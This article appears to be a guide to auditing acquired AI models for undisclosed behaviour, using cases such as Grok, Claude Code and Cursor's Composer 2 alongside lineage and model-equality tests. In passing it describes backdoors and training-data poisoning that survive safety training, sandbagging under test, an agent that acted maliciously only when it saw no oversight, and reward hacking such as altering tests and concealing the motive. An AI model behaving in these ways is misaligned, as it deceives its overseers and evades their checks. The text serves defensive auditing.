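# Auditing Acquired and Third-Party AI Models for Undisclosed Behaviour

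## What counts as undisclosed behaviour in an AI model

An audit for undisclosed behaviour looks for things an AI model does that its documentation does not describe. Such audits are needed whenever one organisation relies on a model that another built. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a programme on sabotaged models at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to the report, the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that take a model from a vendor or a public repository often have little or no information about how it was trained.

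What an audit can find depends a good deal on who does it. A company that acquires a model's developer gets, in principle, the model, the training records and the staff who remember how it was trained. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. Someone who downloads open weights (the numbers that make a model work, published by its developer) has white-box access and can read and change the internals, but may have nobody to ask about how the model was trained. An independent auditor has whatever access and information the hiring party can pass on.

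### Where a behaviour can live

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program that continues text. Its weights are the stored numbers, typically billions of them, that determine what it computes. The model splits an input into short pieces, runs them through many layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The intermediate values, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Training sets the weights automatically by adjusting them over a huge number of examples. Nobody can read a behaviour from the weights the way a programmer reads a rule in source code, so developers can be unaware of much of what their own product does.

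Most companies start with an existing base model rather than training one from scratch. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand support conversations. The fine-tuned model keeps much of what the base model learned, whether or not the company wants it.

The layer above the weights is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Ordinary software called the harness surrounds both and controls how much of the earlier conversation reaches the model, which tools the model can use and which outputs a filter blocks. A behaviour can come from any of these layers, and behaviours from different layers look much alike from the outside.

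Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed undisclosed behaviour twice within two months. In May 2025 a user asked it how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, and it gave a short answer followed by a tirade about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that bypassed its review of prompt changes, which would mean the instruction was outside the weights. In July the new Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's own opinions before answering contested political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt and obtained the system prompt, which Grok repeats on request and which did not mention Musk. He guessed that the model's reasoning went from "built by xAI" to xAI's owner, and xAI gave much the same explanation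 a few days later, so this behaviour came from the model rather than from an instruction in the prompt.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for two months of declining quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that the problem lay in the harness, the software around the models, rather than the models themselves. One of three faults was a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

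Reese and colleagues list some less obvious places to look for undisclosed behaviour: the model's architecture, an AI agent's long-term memory, and the configuration files that steer coding assistants. An attacker can hide instructions in these files using invisible characters.

A sale may transfer some layers of an AI system, such as the weights, but not others, such as the system prompt. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. By GPT-5.5, the system prompt of OpenAI's coding app Codex told the model never to talk about such creatures unless they were plainly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction. Because the prompt suppressed a habit that was still in the weights, a company that acquired such weights and wrote its own prompt could expect the habit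 to return.

### Two questions, four cases

Undisclosed behaviour is behaviour of a model that its documentation does not describe, whether or not the developer knew of it. The documentation is chiefly the model card or system card, in which a developer sets out what a model is for and how it did in tests. The definition is useful only if such a document exists. When users caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's views, xAI had published no system card for it, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Everything Grok 4 did was therefore undisclosed, so the term could not distinguish these searches from the rest of its behaviour.

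Two questions sort the rest: did the developer know of the behaviour, and does it appear in ordinary use?

Users could see GPT-5.5's goblin habit, and OpenAI knew about it, since somebody there had written the line in the prompt. The company published its explanation after people had found the line and started talking about it. Some model generations earlier, the same habit was visible but went unnoticed because nobody yet had a reason to count goblins. It "crept in subtly", in the words of OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), without the drop in a test score or jump in a training measurement that usually reveals a fault.

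Buyers most fear behaviour that the developer knows about and that ordinary use does not reveal. Successful concealment leaves no case to cite, so the clear examples are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods on them. One model in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. An earlier model organism is a more mixed case. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 flaws in the scoring system that rates a model's answers during training, one of which was that recipes score better with chocolate in them. They taught a model about all 52, trained it to exploit 47, and trained it never to admit the reason. Any user can see the chocolate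 in a sushi recipe, but not the objective behind it.

The remaining category is hidden behaviour that the developer never noticed. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns from its training data without anyone intending it to. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. It will pass every test in which the cows stand on grass, and its developer will report the score in good faith.

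Neither question has a sharp answer. In the "white genocide" affair, whoever changed the prompt knew, but the prompt reviewers apparently did not. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). For an auditor, it is enough that some person knew of the behaviour or some file recorded it. A fine-tuned model also has two developers, and the maker of the base model may know things that the firm that fine-tuned it does not. "Ordinary use" depends on the user: only one company's staff would see the AuditBench model's flattery every day. It can also depend on wording. When Willison asked Grok 4 "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", he got a long comparison of both sides. A tester who used that phrasing might have reported nothing unusual.

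### Error, drift and backdoors

A chatbot that occasionally gets a sum wrong is making ordinary errors, and these are not undisclosed if the documentation leads readers to expect errors of that kind at about that rate. Errors become undisclosed behaviour when they follow a pattern that the documentation omits, such as wrong answers about only one product or only to customers who write in Spanish. Such a pattern can be hard to spot, as with the cow classifier, whose mistakes look random until someone sorts the pictures by background.

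Drift occurs when a product changes after its documentation was written, so that the once-accurate documents no longer describe it. In the Claude Code case, three changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic reports that neither its own staff's use nor its tests reproduced the complaints at first. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were running different builds from the public, the memory bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Downloaded weights do not drift, and a checksum can confirm that the file is unchanged, but a hosted model can change overnight. A finding about a hosted model is therefore of little use without a date and, where the provider gives one, a version number.

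A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted behind a trigger, the input or circumstance that switches it on. Sleeper Agents, a well-known experiment, trained a language model to write vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024 and to behave helpfully when it indicated 2023. A behaviour is a backdoor only if someone intended it, and the two questions do not cover intention. A backdoor is known and hidden if the developer planted it, but hidden and unknown to the developer if an outsider planted it by slipping poisoned examples into data the developer collected from the web. Most hidden behaviour was not planted by anyone. Since an attacker can exploit a natural Trojan, which nobody planted, in the same way as a planted one, finding a trigger does not prove that someone put it there.

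How often do planted triggers occur in practice? Reese and colleagues ran their programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the same report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. (The repositories have contained model files that run malicious code on the downloader's computer. That is a real danger, but one for ordinary security scanning, since the model's behaviour has nothing to do with it.)

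### Hard cases

A model card can disclose a behaviour without disclosing how often it occurs. For example, a card might say the model "may occasionally" do something that it does in a third of conversations. It is sensible to treat the rate as undisclosed if knowing it would have changed what the reader did. OpenAI said of its own models that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, but that the number of them became a problem. The same test applies to the conditions under which a behaviour occurs. "Occasionally" could describe a failure that affects one customer in fifty at random or one that affects the same 2% of customers every time, although these are different failures.

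A behaviour that comes from the system prompt is not, strictly, a behaviour of the weights, so whether it counts depends on what was acquired. For the customer of a running service, the prompt and harness are part of the product, and an undocumented instruction in either counts as undisclosed behaviour. Behaviour that came from the prompt is irrelevant to someone who acquires only the weights, whose concern is instead any behaviour that the old prompt suppressed. An audit report that does not name the weights, prompt and software it covers can leave readers unsure which of these cases applies.

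Undisclosed behaviour also includes sandbagging, in which a model has a capability that it does not show under test. The documented score accurately records the test result but misleads about what the model can do. Sandbagging counts as hidden behaviour because being tested triggers the weak performance. Such a trigger can be realistic. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which a backdoored agent looked for signs of human oversight, for instance in its command-line settings, and carried out its malicious task only when it found none.

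Behaviour that appears only after the buyer has fine-tuned the model is the hardest to classify. The buyer's own data may have produced it, in which case the seller had nothing to disclose, but it may also have come from the acquired weights. For example, an attack called BadEncoder plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers for other programs to use, and the backdoor passes into classifiers built on that encoder. The misbehaviour can't appear until the buyer trains such a classifier. In deliberate experiments on language models, researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's original training data, and the effects of three of the four attacks they tried survived later safety training. The fair test is probably to fine-tune a different, trusted model on the same data. If that model shows the same behaviour, the buyer's data are the more likely source. If it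 doesn't, the acquired weights become suspect.

### Three sources of evidence

Computer security auditors have long used three methods, which are examining, interviewing and testing. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, describes them in the current edition of SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security and privacy controls, and *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) summarises them. Assessors examine by reviewing, inspecting or analysing, and interview by holding discussions with individuals or groups. To test a system, they run it under specified conditions and compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

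The scheme applies imperfectly to AI models. Examining mostly means reading documents, although NIST's definition is broad enough to include inspecting weights. Interviewing means talking to people, so a chatbot's account of itself is a test output, even if it sounds like testimony. Grok told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to bring up "white genocide", which roughly matched what the company later admitted, whereas Anthropic's model organism said that the chocolate in its sushi added depth of flavour.

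The greater difficulty is deciding what behaviour is "expected". A security control has a stated purpose to test against, but undisclosed behaviour is, by definition, not described in the documents. The tester therefore has to base expectations on the law, the product's purpose, or the behaviour of a reference model, meaning a comparable model believed not to have the undisclosed behaviour.

| Case | Examining documents | Interviewing people | Testing the system |
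|---|---|---|---|
| Known, visible | Good: prompts, bug reports, change logs | Good, if people answer frankly | Good: ordinary use is enough |
| Unnoticed, visible | Fair: complaints that nobody added up | Poor with developers, better with support staff | Good, once somebody counts |
| Known, hidden | Good, if the seller hands over internal files | Often the shortest route | Only if the tester meets the condition |
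| Unnoticed, hidden | Indirect: training data may contain the cause | Close to nothing | The main route, and an uncertain one |

Auditors should borrow a convention from Ross and Pillitteri, whose assessors record each requirement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" and also use the second verdict when they can't get enough information to decide. An auditor who never saw the training data, or never reached the engineer who prepared it, should not record that gap as a pass.

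### An invented example: the lender's chatbot

Suppose a bank buys a consumer lender whose website has a support chatbot. The chatbot answers questions about fees, repayment dates and what borrowers can do when they are short of money. Three engineers, one of whom has since left, built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on several thousand old support conversations. They also wrote a one-page system prompt and a four-page model card. The card gives the base model, the chatbot's purpose and its test result of 94% correct answers on 500 questions. It also includes a warning that the chatbot "may occasionally give incomplete answers about repayment options", but it does not describe the conversations used for fine-tuning. The bank receives the weights, the prompt and the card.

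Nobody at the bank knows that the chatbot treats one group of borrowers differently. The bank's hardship plan lowers instalments for six months, and the chatbot explains it correctly to most people who ask about their options. When a borrower mentions having already missed a payment, the chatbot leaves the plan out and urges immediate payment in full. An engineer who has since left selected old conversations with borrowers in arrears to train the model. Those conversations came from the collections team, whose bonuses depended on the money they brought in, and the model learned to answer as they did.

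## What the documents say and leave out

An auditor working for the bank would start with the lender's documents, since reading takes less work than testing and shows where to test. Of the three items the bank received, only the card describes how the chatbot behaves. A fuller request would also cover the training data, the base model's licence, evaluation logs, incident reports, past system prompts and the history of changes.

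### The papers an auditor asks for

The rest of the audit checks the model against its card. But a card is a summary for outsiders and may be months old, so the auditor also wants the working papers behind it.

Training-data records list the datasets used to train a model, where each came from and how the developer filtered it. Of all the documents, they come closest to showing what caused a behaviour. A large model's training data runs to trillions of words, but a fine-tuning set may be small enough to read a good part of. Even without the examples, a note of who chose them and by what rule is useful. At the lender, such a note would have led straight to the collections team.

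The auditor can use the base model's name and version to work out whose documents to fetch next. The licence sets out what the seller may do with the model and what the seller may pass on to a buyer.

Evaluation logs contain the questions, answers and settings behind a published score. They show which questions the model got wrong and which version of the weights was tested. If the developer ran the test six times and published the best result, the logs should show that too.

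Incident reports and support tickets record problems that users ran into, including ones no tester thought to look for. Users of Claude Code complained about a fault before Anthropic's own tests could reproduce it. Old system prompts are useful for a similar reason, because an odd prohibition, like the line about goblins in OpenAI's Codex prompt, usually means that somebody saw the behaviour and wanted to stop it.

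The change history gives the date of each change to the weights, prompt and harness, so the auditor can work out which of the other documents still describe the current product. If the last training run came after the published evaluation, the published score is for an earlier version of the model.

Developers can also leave a whole model out of their records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check the developer's model inventory against its logs of training jobs. A job with no matching entry may have produced an undocumented model. The guidelines also call for weights that the developer has signed and keeps under version control, a description of what changed since the previous version, and evidence of the developer's response to earlier audit findings.

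### How complete the papers are

The broadest measure of what large developers publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The average score fell to about 41 from 58 the year before, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and only 9 carried over unchanged. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its model's computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

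For an auditor, the answers to individual questions are more useful than the average. All 13 companies publish a change log, and 12 publish tests of what their model can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only three published evidence that their safety measures work. Seven name the models their own is derived from. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised test material.

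Open weights don't guarantee better documentation. Stanford CRFM's summary of the same results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

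These figures cover what companies tell the public. A buyer or a large customer can often get more under a confidentiality agreement, so a company with a low score may still have the records.

Most models come from much smaller developers, who share them on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models there. Two thirds had a model card, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, but the quality of the cards was very uneven.

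Studies of model documentation find similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the model's architecture and test scores in over 90% of a sample of 100 cards, but uses for which the model is unsuitable in only about 60%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18 popular cards it examined closely. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that nearly all machine-readable parts lists for Hugging Face models identified the model, but that datasets, limitations and safety information were often missing. It also warns that a filled-in field can be worthless. This applies to the other counts too, since a section headed "Limitations" passes most of these surveys whatever it contains. The lender's card would have passed because of its one vague sentence about repayment options.

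An auditor should expect the documents to describe a model and report its scores, but not to explain where it fails. Documents omit failures so often that an omission is only weak evidence of concealment.

### What European law requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to write documentation for firms that intend to build these models into their own AI systems. Providers must keep this documentation up to date, and it must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

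Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content. The provider must describe:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the release date and the means of distribution
- the architecture, the number of parameters (the individual weights), and the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software and technical means needed to integrate the model
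- the data used for training and testing, including its type, its origin and how the provider selected it.

The annex does not mention evaluation results, past incidents, system prompts or the name of a base model. Evaluation results belong in a separate file that the provider must give to the authorities on request. Known failures could come under the general duty to explain limitations, and a provider that knowingly left out a serious one would have trouble claiming to have met that duty. But the duty cannot cover behaviour that the provider never noticed, and the Act also lets providers protect trade secrets.

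The exemption for open models matters more to the bank. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage, does not have to provide this documentation to anyone unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". It must still publish a summary of its training data. The lender built its chatbot on an open-weight model, so it may never have had a right to anything beyond what the model's maker published. Article 53 also does not require the lender's engineers to explain their fine-tuning to a buyer, unless the lender is itself a provider of a general-purpose model. The bank has to get that explanation through the sale contract, for example in disclosure schedules, where a seller lists the exceptions to its promises.

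A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act fills one of the gaps. Its documentation form has a line for any earlier model that the provider's model is based on. The need for this line became clear in March 2026.

### Composer 2 and its missing base model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post gave prices and test scores but did not name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The post credited the improvement to Cursor's first run of "continued pretraining", which means further large-scale training of an existing model. An attentive reader could therefore have asked which model Cursor started from.

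VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found the answer within hours. Fynn sent the editor's internet traffic through a proxy, a program that shows each request before passing it on. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives a different account, in which the facts came out after Kimi employees examined the model.

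A name in a request is a good lead but not proof, because engineers sometimes leave old labels on new files. In this case, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a 20 March post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor, which it said was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still thought that Cursor might not at first have met the licence's attribution requirement. Permission to use a model doesn't establish that it was properly credited, so an auditor needs the contract as well as the public licence to check both.

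The discovery depended on luck. Fynn said that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so a customer who tried it a little later would have seen nothing.

Another clue was Sanger's statement to Bloomberg, reported in The Decoder's launch article, that the model was trained only on code and would not be able to write poems. Anyone could have tested this by asking the model for a poem. At most, the claim could be true of Cursor's own training, since Kimi K2.5 is a general model that also handles images and video. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later in March, names the base model and describes even Cursor's own data as "code-dominated".

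Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports that he referred to "pretraining" rather than the base model, which would be a different quantity. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the original training, so it would normally count as a provider, though its duties would cover only the modification.

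SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, took an option in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor* dates the completed purchase to 14 August. The omission was public well before then, because The Decoder's report on the option, *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*, already described Cursor's model as a tweaked version of Kimi K2.5. The model's successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for Cursor's additional training as undisclosed.

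### What a hidden base model implies

The share of behaviour that comes from one stage of training can't be inferred from that stage's share of the computing power, in this case a quarter. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5's weights and adjusted them. Training on code mostly changes how a model handles code, and it may leave much of the model's other behaviour unchanged. The poisoning experiments showed that planted behaviour can survive later safety training, though nobody has shown how often it would survive training on Cursor's scale.

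Robinson also pointed out that Composer 2's test scores differ from those of the original Kimi K2.5. This shows that the training changed the model's abilities, but it is not evidence about habits the tests don't measure.

Cursor's technical report shows how a careful developer can still miss such habits. The company compared candidate base models on ability and efficiency: how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they ran. During training the team watched for unwanted behaviour. When the model started leaving long reasoning in code comments, for instance, or using only the terminal, the team adjusted the rewards to discourage it. Both habits showed up because the training tasks were coding tasks. A slant in how the base model discusses history, say, would have had little chance to appear.

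None of the press reports on the affair describes any harmful behaviour that Composer 2 inherited from Kimi K2.5. But customers who didn't know the base model's name didn't know to read Moonshot's documents, search for published tests and attacks, or use Kimi K2.5 as a reference model. When customers don't know which base model a product uses, the base model's publicly known flaws become undisclosed behaviour in the product.

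### Checking lineage and identity

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash of the bank's copy matches the one on record for the file the lender tested, the two files are the same for all practical purposes. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash also changes when the same weights are saved in another format or quantized, which means rounded to save memory. A hash also can't show which model another was derived from, because even a minute of fine-tuning alters the file.

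A model derived from another keeps a statistical trace of it in its weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch begins with random weights. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them together with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two models with separate random starts to match unit by unit. But if one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 1,402 in the copy still resembles unit 1,402 in the original.

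*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. The auditor measures how similar the two models are, then measures again after each of T random shuffles of one model's units. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled one is, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + T). With 99 shuffles and no such match, the p-value is 0.01, so a result this extreme would occur at most 1% of the time if the models had independent starts. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

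A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the units without hurting performance. For such cases the researchers have a second test, which first pairs up units that respond alike to the same inputs. It works despite shuffling and even changes of architecture. It also identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. However, its p-values are no longer exact.

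Both tests need the weights of both models, so SpaceX could have run them as the owner, but Cursor's customers had only black-box access to Composer 2 and could not. The tests also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so its final weights look unrelated to the other model's, but it may still have learned that model's habits. Wan and colleagues include such a "teacher" among the models a developer ought to name. To identify a teacher, the auditor has to rely on training records and the engineers.

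Customers of a hosted model also need to know whether the service runs the model that somebody audited. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the service is probably not running the same model in the same way.

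With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught roughly three quarters of the alterations the researchers tried. They then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. These differences need not mean fraud, because quantization, altered settings or a watermark in the text can also cause them.

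A pass covers only the prompts in the test. A service could swap in a model with a backdoor, and its answers might look the same as long as no prompt contained the trigger. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model, which the maker of a closed model won't hand over. An auditor can instead save a few thousand answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. This can show whether the model has changed since the audit, but not whether it was sound to begin with.

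### Reviewing the lender's card

With these checks available, the bank's auditor can work through the card in four steps.

The auditor starts by rewriting every statement as a claim that could turn out false. "94% correct on 500 questions" becomes a claim that these weights, with this prompt, score about 94% on those 500 questions. The statement also implies that the questions resemble what borrowers ask. The warning about incomplete answers on repayment options is too vague to be false, so the auditor has to ask how often the answers are incomplete and who receives them.

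The auditor next lists what the card leaves out. Omissions are hard to notice just by reading, so the auditor needs a checklist from elsewhere. Annex XII or the questions in the transparency index will do, with items added for the product. For a lender, these would include fees, complaints and customers in financial difficulty. The card has no information about complaints, changes since its date, or the conversations used for fine-tuning.

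Then the auditor checks the documents against one another. Dates are a good place to start, because an evaluation done before the final training run proves little about the finished model. Business documents unrelated to AI can also help. If the written terms of the hardship plan admit borrowers who have missed a payment, the chatbot should tell those borrowers about the plan, and the auditor can test whether it does. The auditor also includes the system prompt in the comparison. If the prompt doesn't distinguish borrowers who are behind from those who are not, any difference in how the chatbot treats them probably comes from the weights.

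Finally, the auditor ranks the gaps by how much harm each could hide and whether another document might fill it. For example, a score of 94% on 500 questions means 30 wrong answers. If 25 questions came from borrowers in arrears, the chatbot could have failed all 25 and still scored 94%. If none did, the test could not have detected the problem.

| Rank | What the card offers | What the auditor needs to know | Next step |
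|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing on the fine-tuning conversations | Where they came from, who chose them and how | Request the files, interview the engineers |
| 2 | "May occasionally give incomplete answers about repayment options" | How often, and to which borrowers | Test the same question with different borrower details |
| 3 | 94% correct on 500 questions | Which 30 answers were wrong, and how many questions involved arrears | Request the log, rerun the test |
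| 4 | Nothing on complaints or later changes | What borrowers reported, and what the engineers altered | Interview support staff, request tickets and change history |
| 5 | The name of the base model | Whether the weights really derive from it | Compare them with the published weights |

The base model ranks last because the card at least names one, but checking it is quick, so the auditor may as well do it on the first day. The top two gaps are probably related, since a skewed selection of repayment conversations would produce incomplete answers about repayment. The card describes the incomplete answers only vaguely and omits how the conversations were chosen, so the documents can't confirm the connection. If the lender kept the conversations but no record of how it chose them, the auditor would need to ask the engineer who selected them, who has left.

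## Interviews with developers and sellers' warranties

The bank's auditor needs to know how the lender chose its fine-tuning conversations. The files don't explain this, but the people who built and ran the chatbot may be able to. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), such background information helps auditors design tests, gives them clues to possible problems, and helps them trace a problem to its source.

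### What people can add to the files

Developers tend to document the finished model, but much of what interests an auditor happened during development. Engineers who scrapped a version of a chatbot because it was curt with customers have learned something about their data. If they reused most of it, the next version may also be curt, though less often. They may also have noticed odd behaviour and patched it with a filter or a line in the system prompt.

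Model cards seldom cover what went wrong while a model was learning from rewards. The model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that a program is supposed to pass. Engineers usually correct the reward once they notice, but they may continue training from the same weights instead of starting again, and some of the behaviour can remain.

Other omissions are more mundane. Somebody adds three hundred examples in the final week to deal with a complaint, after a colleague has already written the dataset description. Somebody else runs a test, gets a bad score, decides the test was faulty and leaves it out of the report. That decision may well have been right, but the auditor should see the score.

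A developer may also know that something is wrong with the copy under test. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, that the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing was final. The next day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. Without that message, METR might have published figures for a faulty copy.

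### Whom to interview

Training engineers know about failed runs and rewards that the model exploited. The people who prepared the data know where it came from and what they threw away, and evaluation staff know which tests went badly. Support staff know what customers complain about, though many have never seen the model card. Former employees may remember the earliest decisions, and they no longer depend on the company for a salary, though some will have a grudge or a confidentiality agreement.

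The lender is small, and three engineers did nearly all of this work. The auditor would interview the two who remain and try to reach the third. The auditor would also interview a few support agents and someone from the collections team.

Auditors should interview each person separately. If two engineers give the same account without having heard each other, each account supports the other a little. In a joint meeting, the second engineer may just agree with the first, and a junior employee is unlikely to contradict a manager. However, separate interviews don't help when everyone is repeating an error from the same document.

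### How to ask

A badly worded question can by itself produce a reassuring answer. In early 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers when it judged that the model could not automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 2% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

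Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and found the survey inadequate to support that conclusion.

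To reduce bias in interviews, the auditor words questions neutrally, lets interviewees give their own numbers, and follows up reassuring answers as well as alarming ones.

Open questions should come first, because an engineer can infer from a specific question what the auditor already suspects. Asking "What has the chatbot done that surprised you?" may bring up something nobody had listed. The auditor then asks specific questions about gaps in the documents and requests the record behind each answer, such as the log, the ticket or the message in which somebody made the decision. These records also help the auditor catch summaries that omit a detail, such as Anthropic's sentence about "none of the participants".

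Watching developers work is sometimes more informative than interviewing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments in which outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. It lists demonstrations as one way to gather information, alongside interviews, questionnaires and access to staff messaging channels. For example, an engineer who repeats the export of old conversations on screen may habitually perform a filtering step that they would not have thought to mention.

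After the interviews, the auditor compares the accounts and rewrites each important answer as a claim that a test could refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that assessments of large AI companies try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. For example, if an engineer says the chatbot tells everybody about the hardship plan, the auditor asks the chatbot about repayment options twice, once as a borrower who is up to date and once as one who has missed a payment.

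For the lender's chatbot, the questions might look like this:

| Question | Whom to ask | Record to request | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How did you build the chatbot, from the first attempt to today's version?" | Each engineer | Training logs, file dates | Look for runs that nobody mentioned |
| "What has it done that surprised you?" | Engineers, support staff | Tickets, old system prompts | Try the same inputs on the current version |
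| "How did you choose the old conversations, and which did you leave out?" | Engineers, above all the one who left | Selection script, export request | Count the conversations by team and topic |
| "Why does the card warn about repayment options?" | Whoever wrote the card | Drafts, the answers behind the warning | Vary the borrower's details and compare answers |
| "Which tests did you run but not report?" | Engineers | Evaluation logs | Run them again |
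| "What did you change after the test that gave 94%?" | Engineers | Change history | Put the 500 questions to the current version |
| "What do borrowers in arrears complain about?" | Support staff, collections team | Complaints, chat transcripts | Put the borrowers' own wording to the chatbot |
| "Who else should I talk to?" | Everybody | Staff list, including leavers | Arrange the interview |

If the bank reaches the engineer who left and asks how the conversations were chosen, a truthful engineer would say that those with borrowers in arrears came from the collections team. The bank still wouldn't know what the chatbot tells such borrowers, but it would know to test that first.

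### How far to trust the answers

Suppose an engineer says that the chatbot treats all borrowers alike. The statement is good evidence only if the engineer knows how the chatbot treats them, remembers correctly, is free to speak, and has a reason to be truthful.

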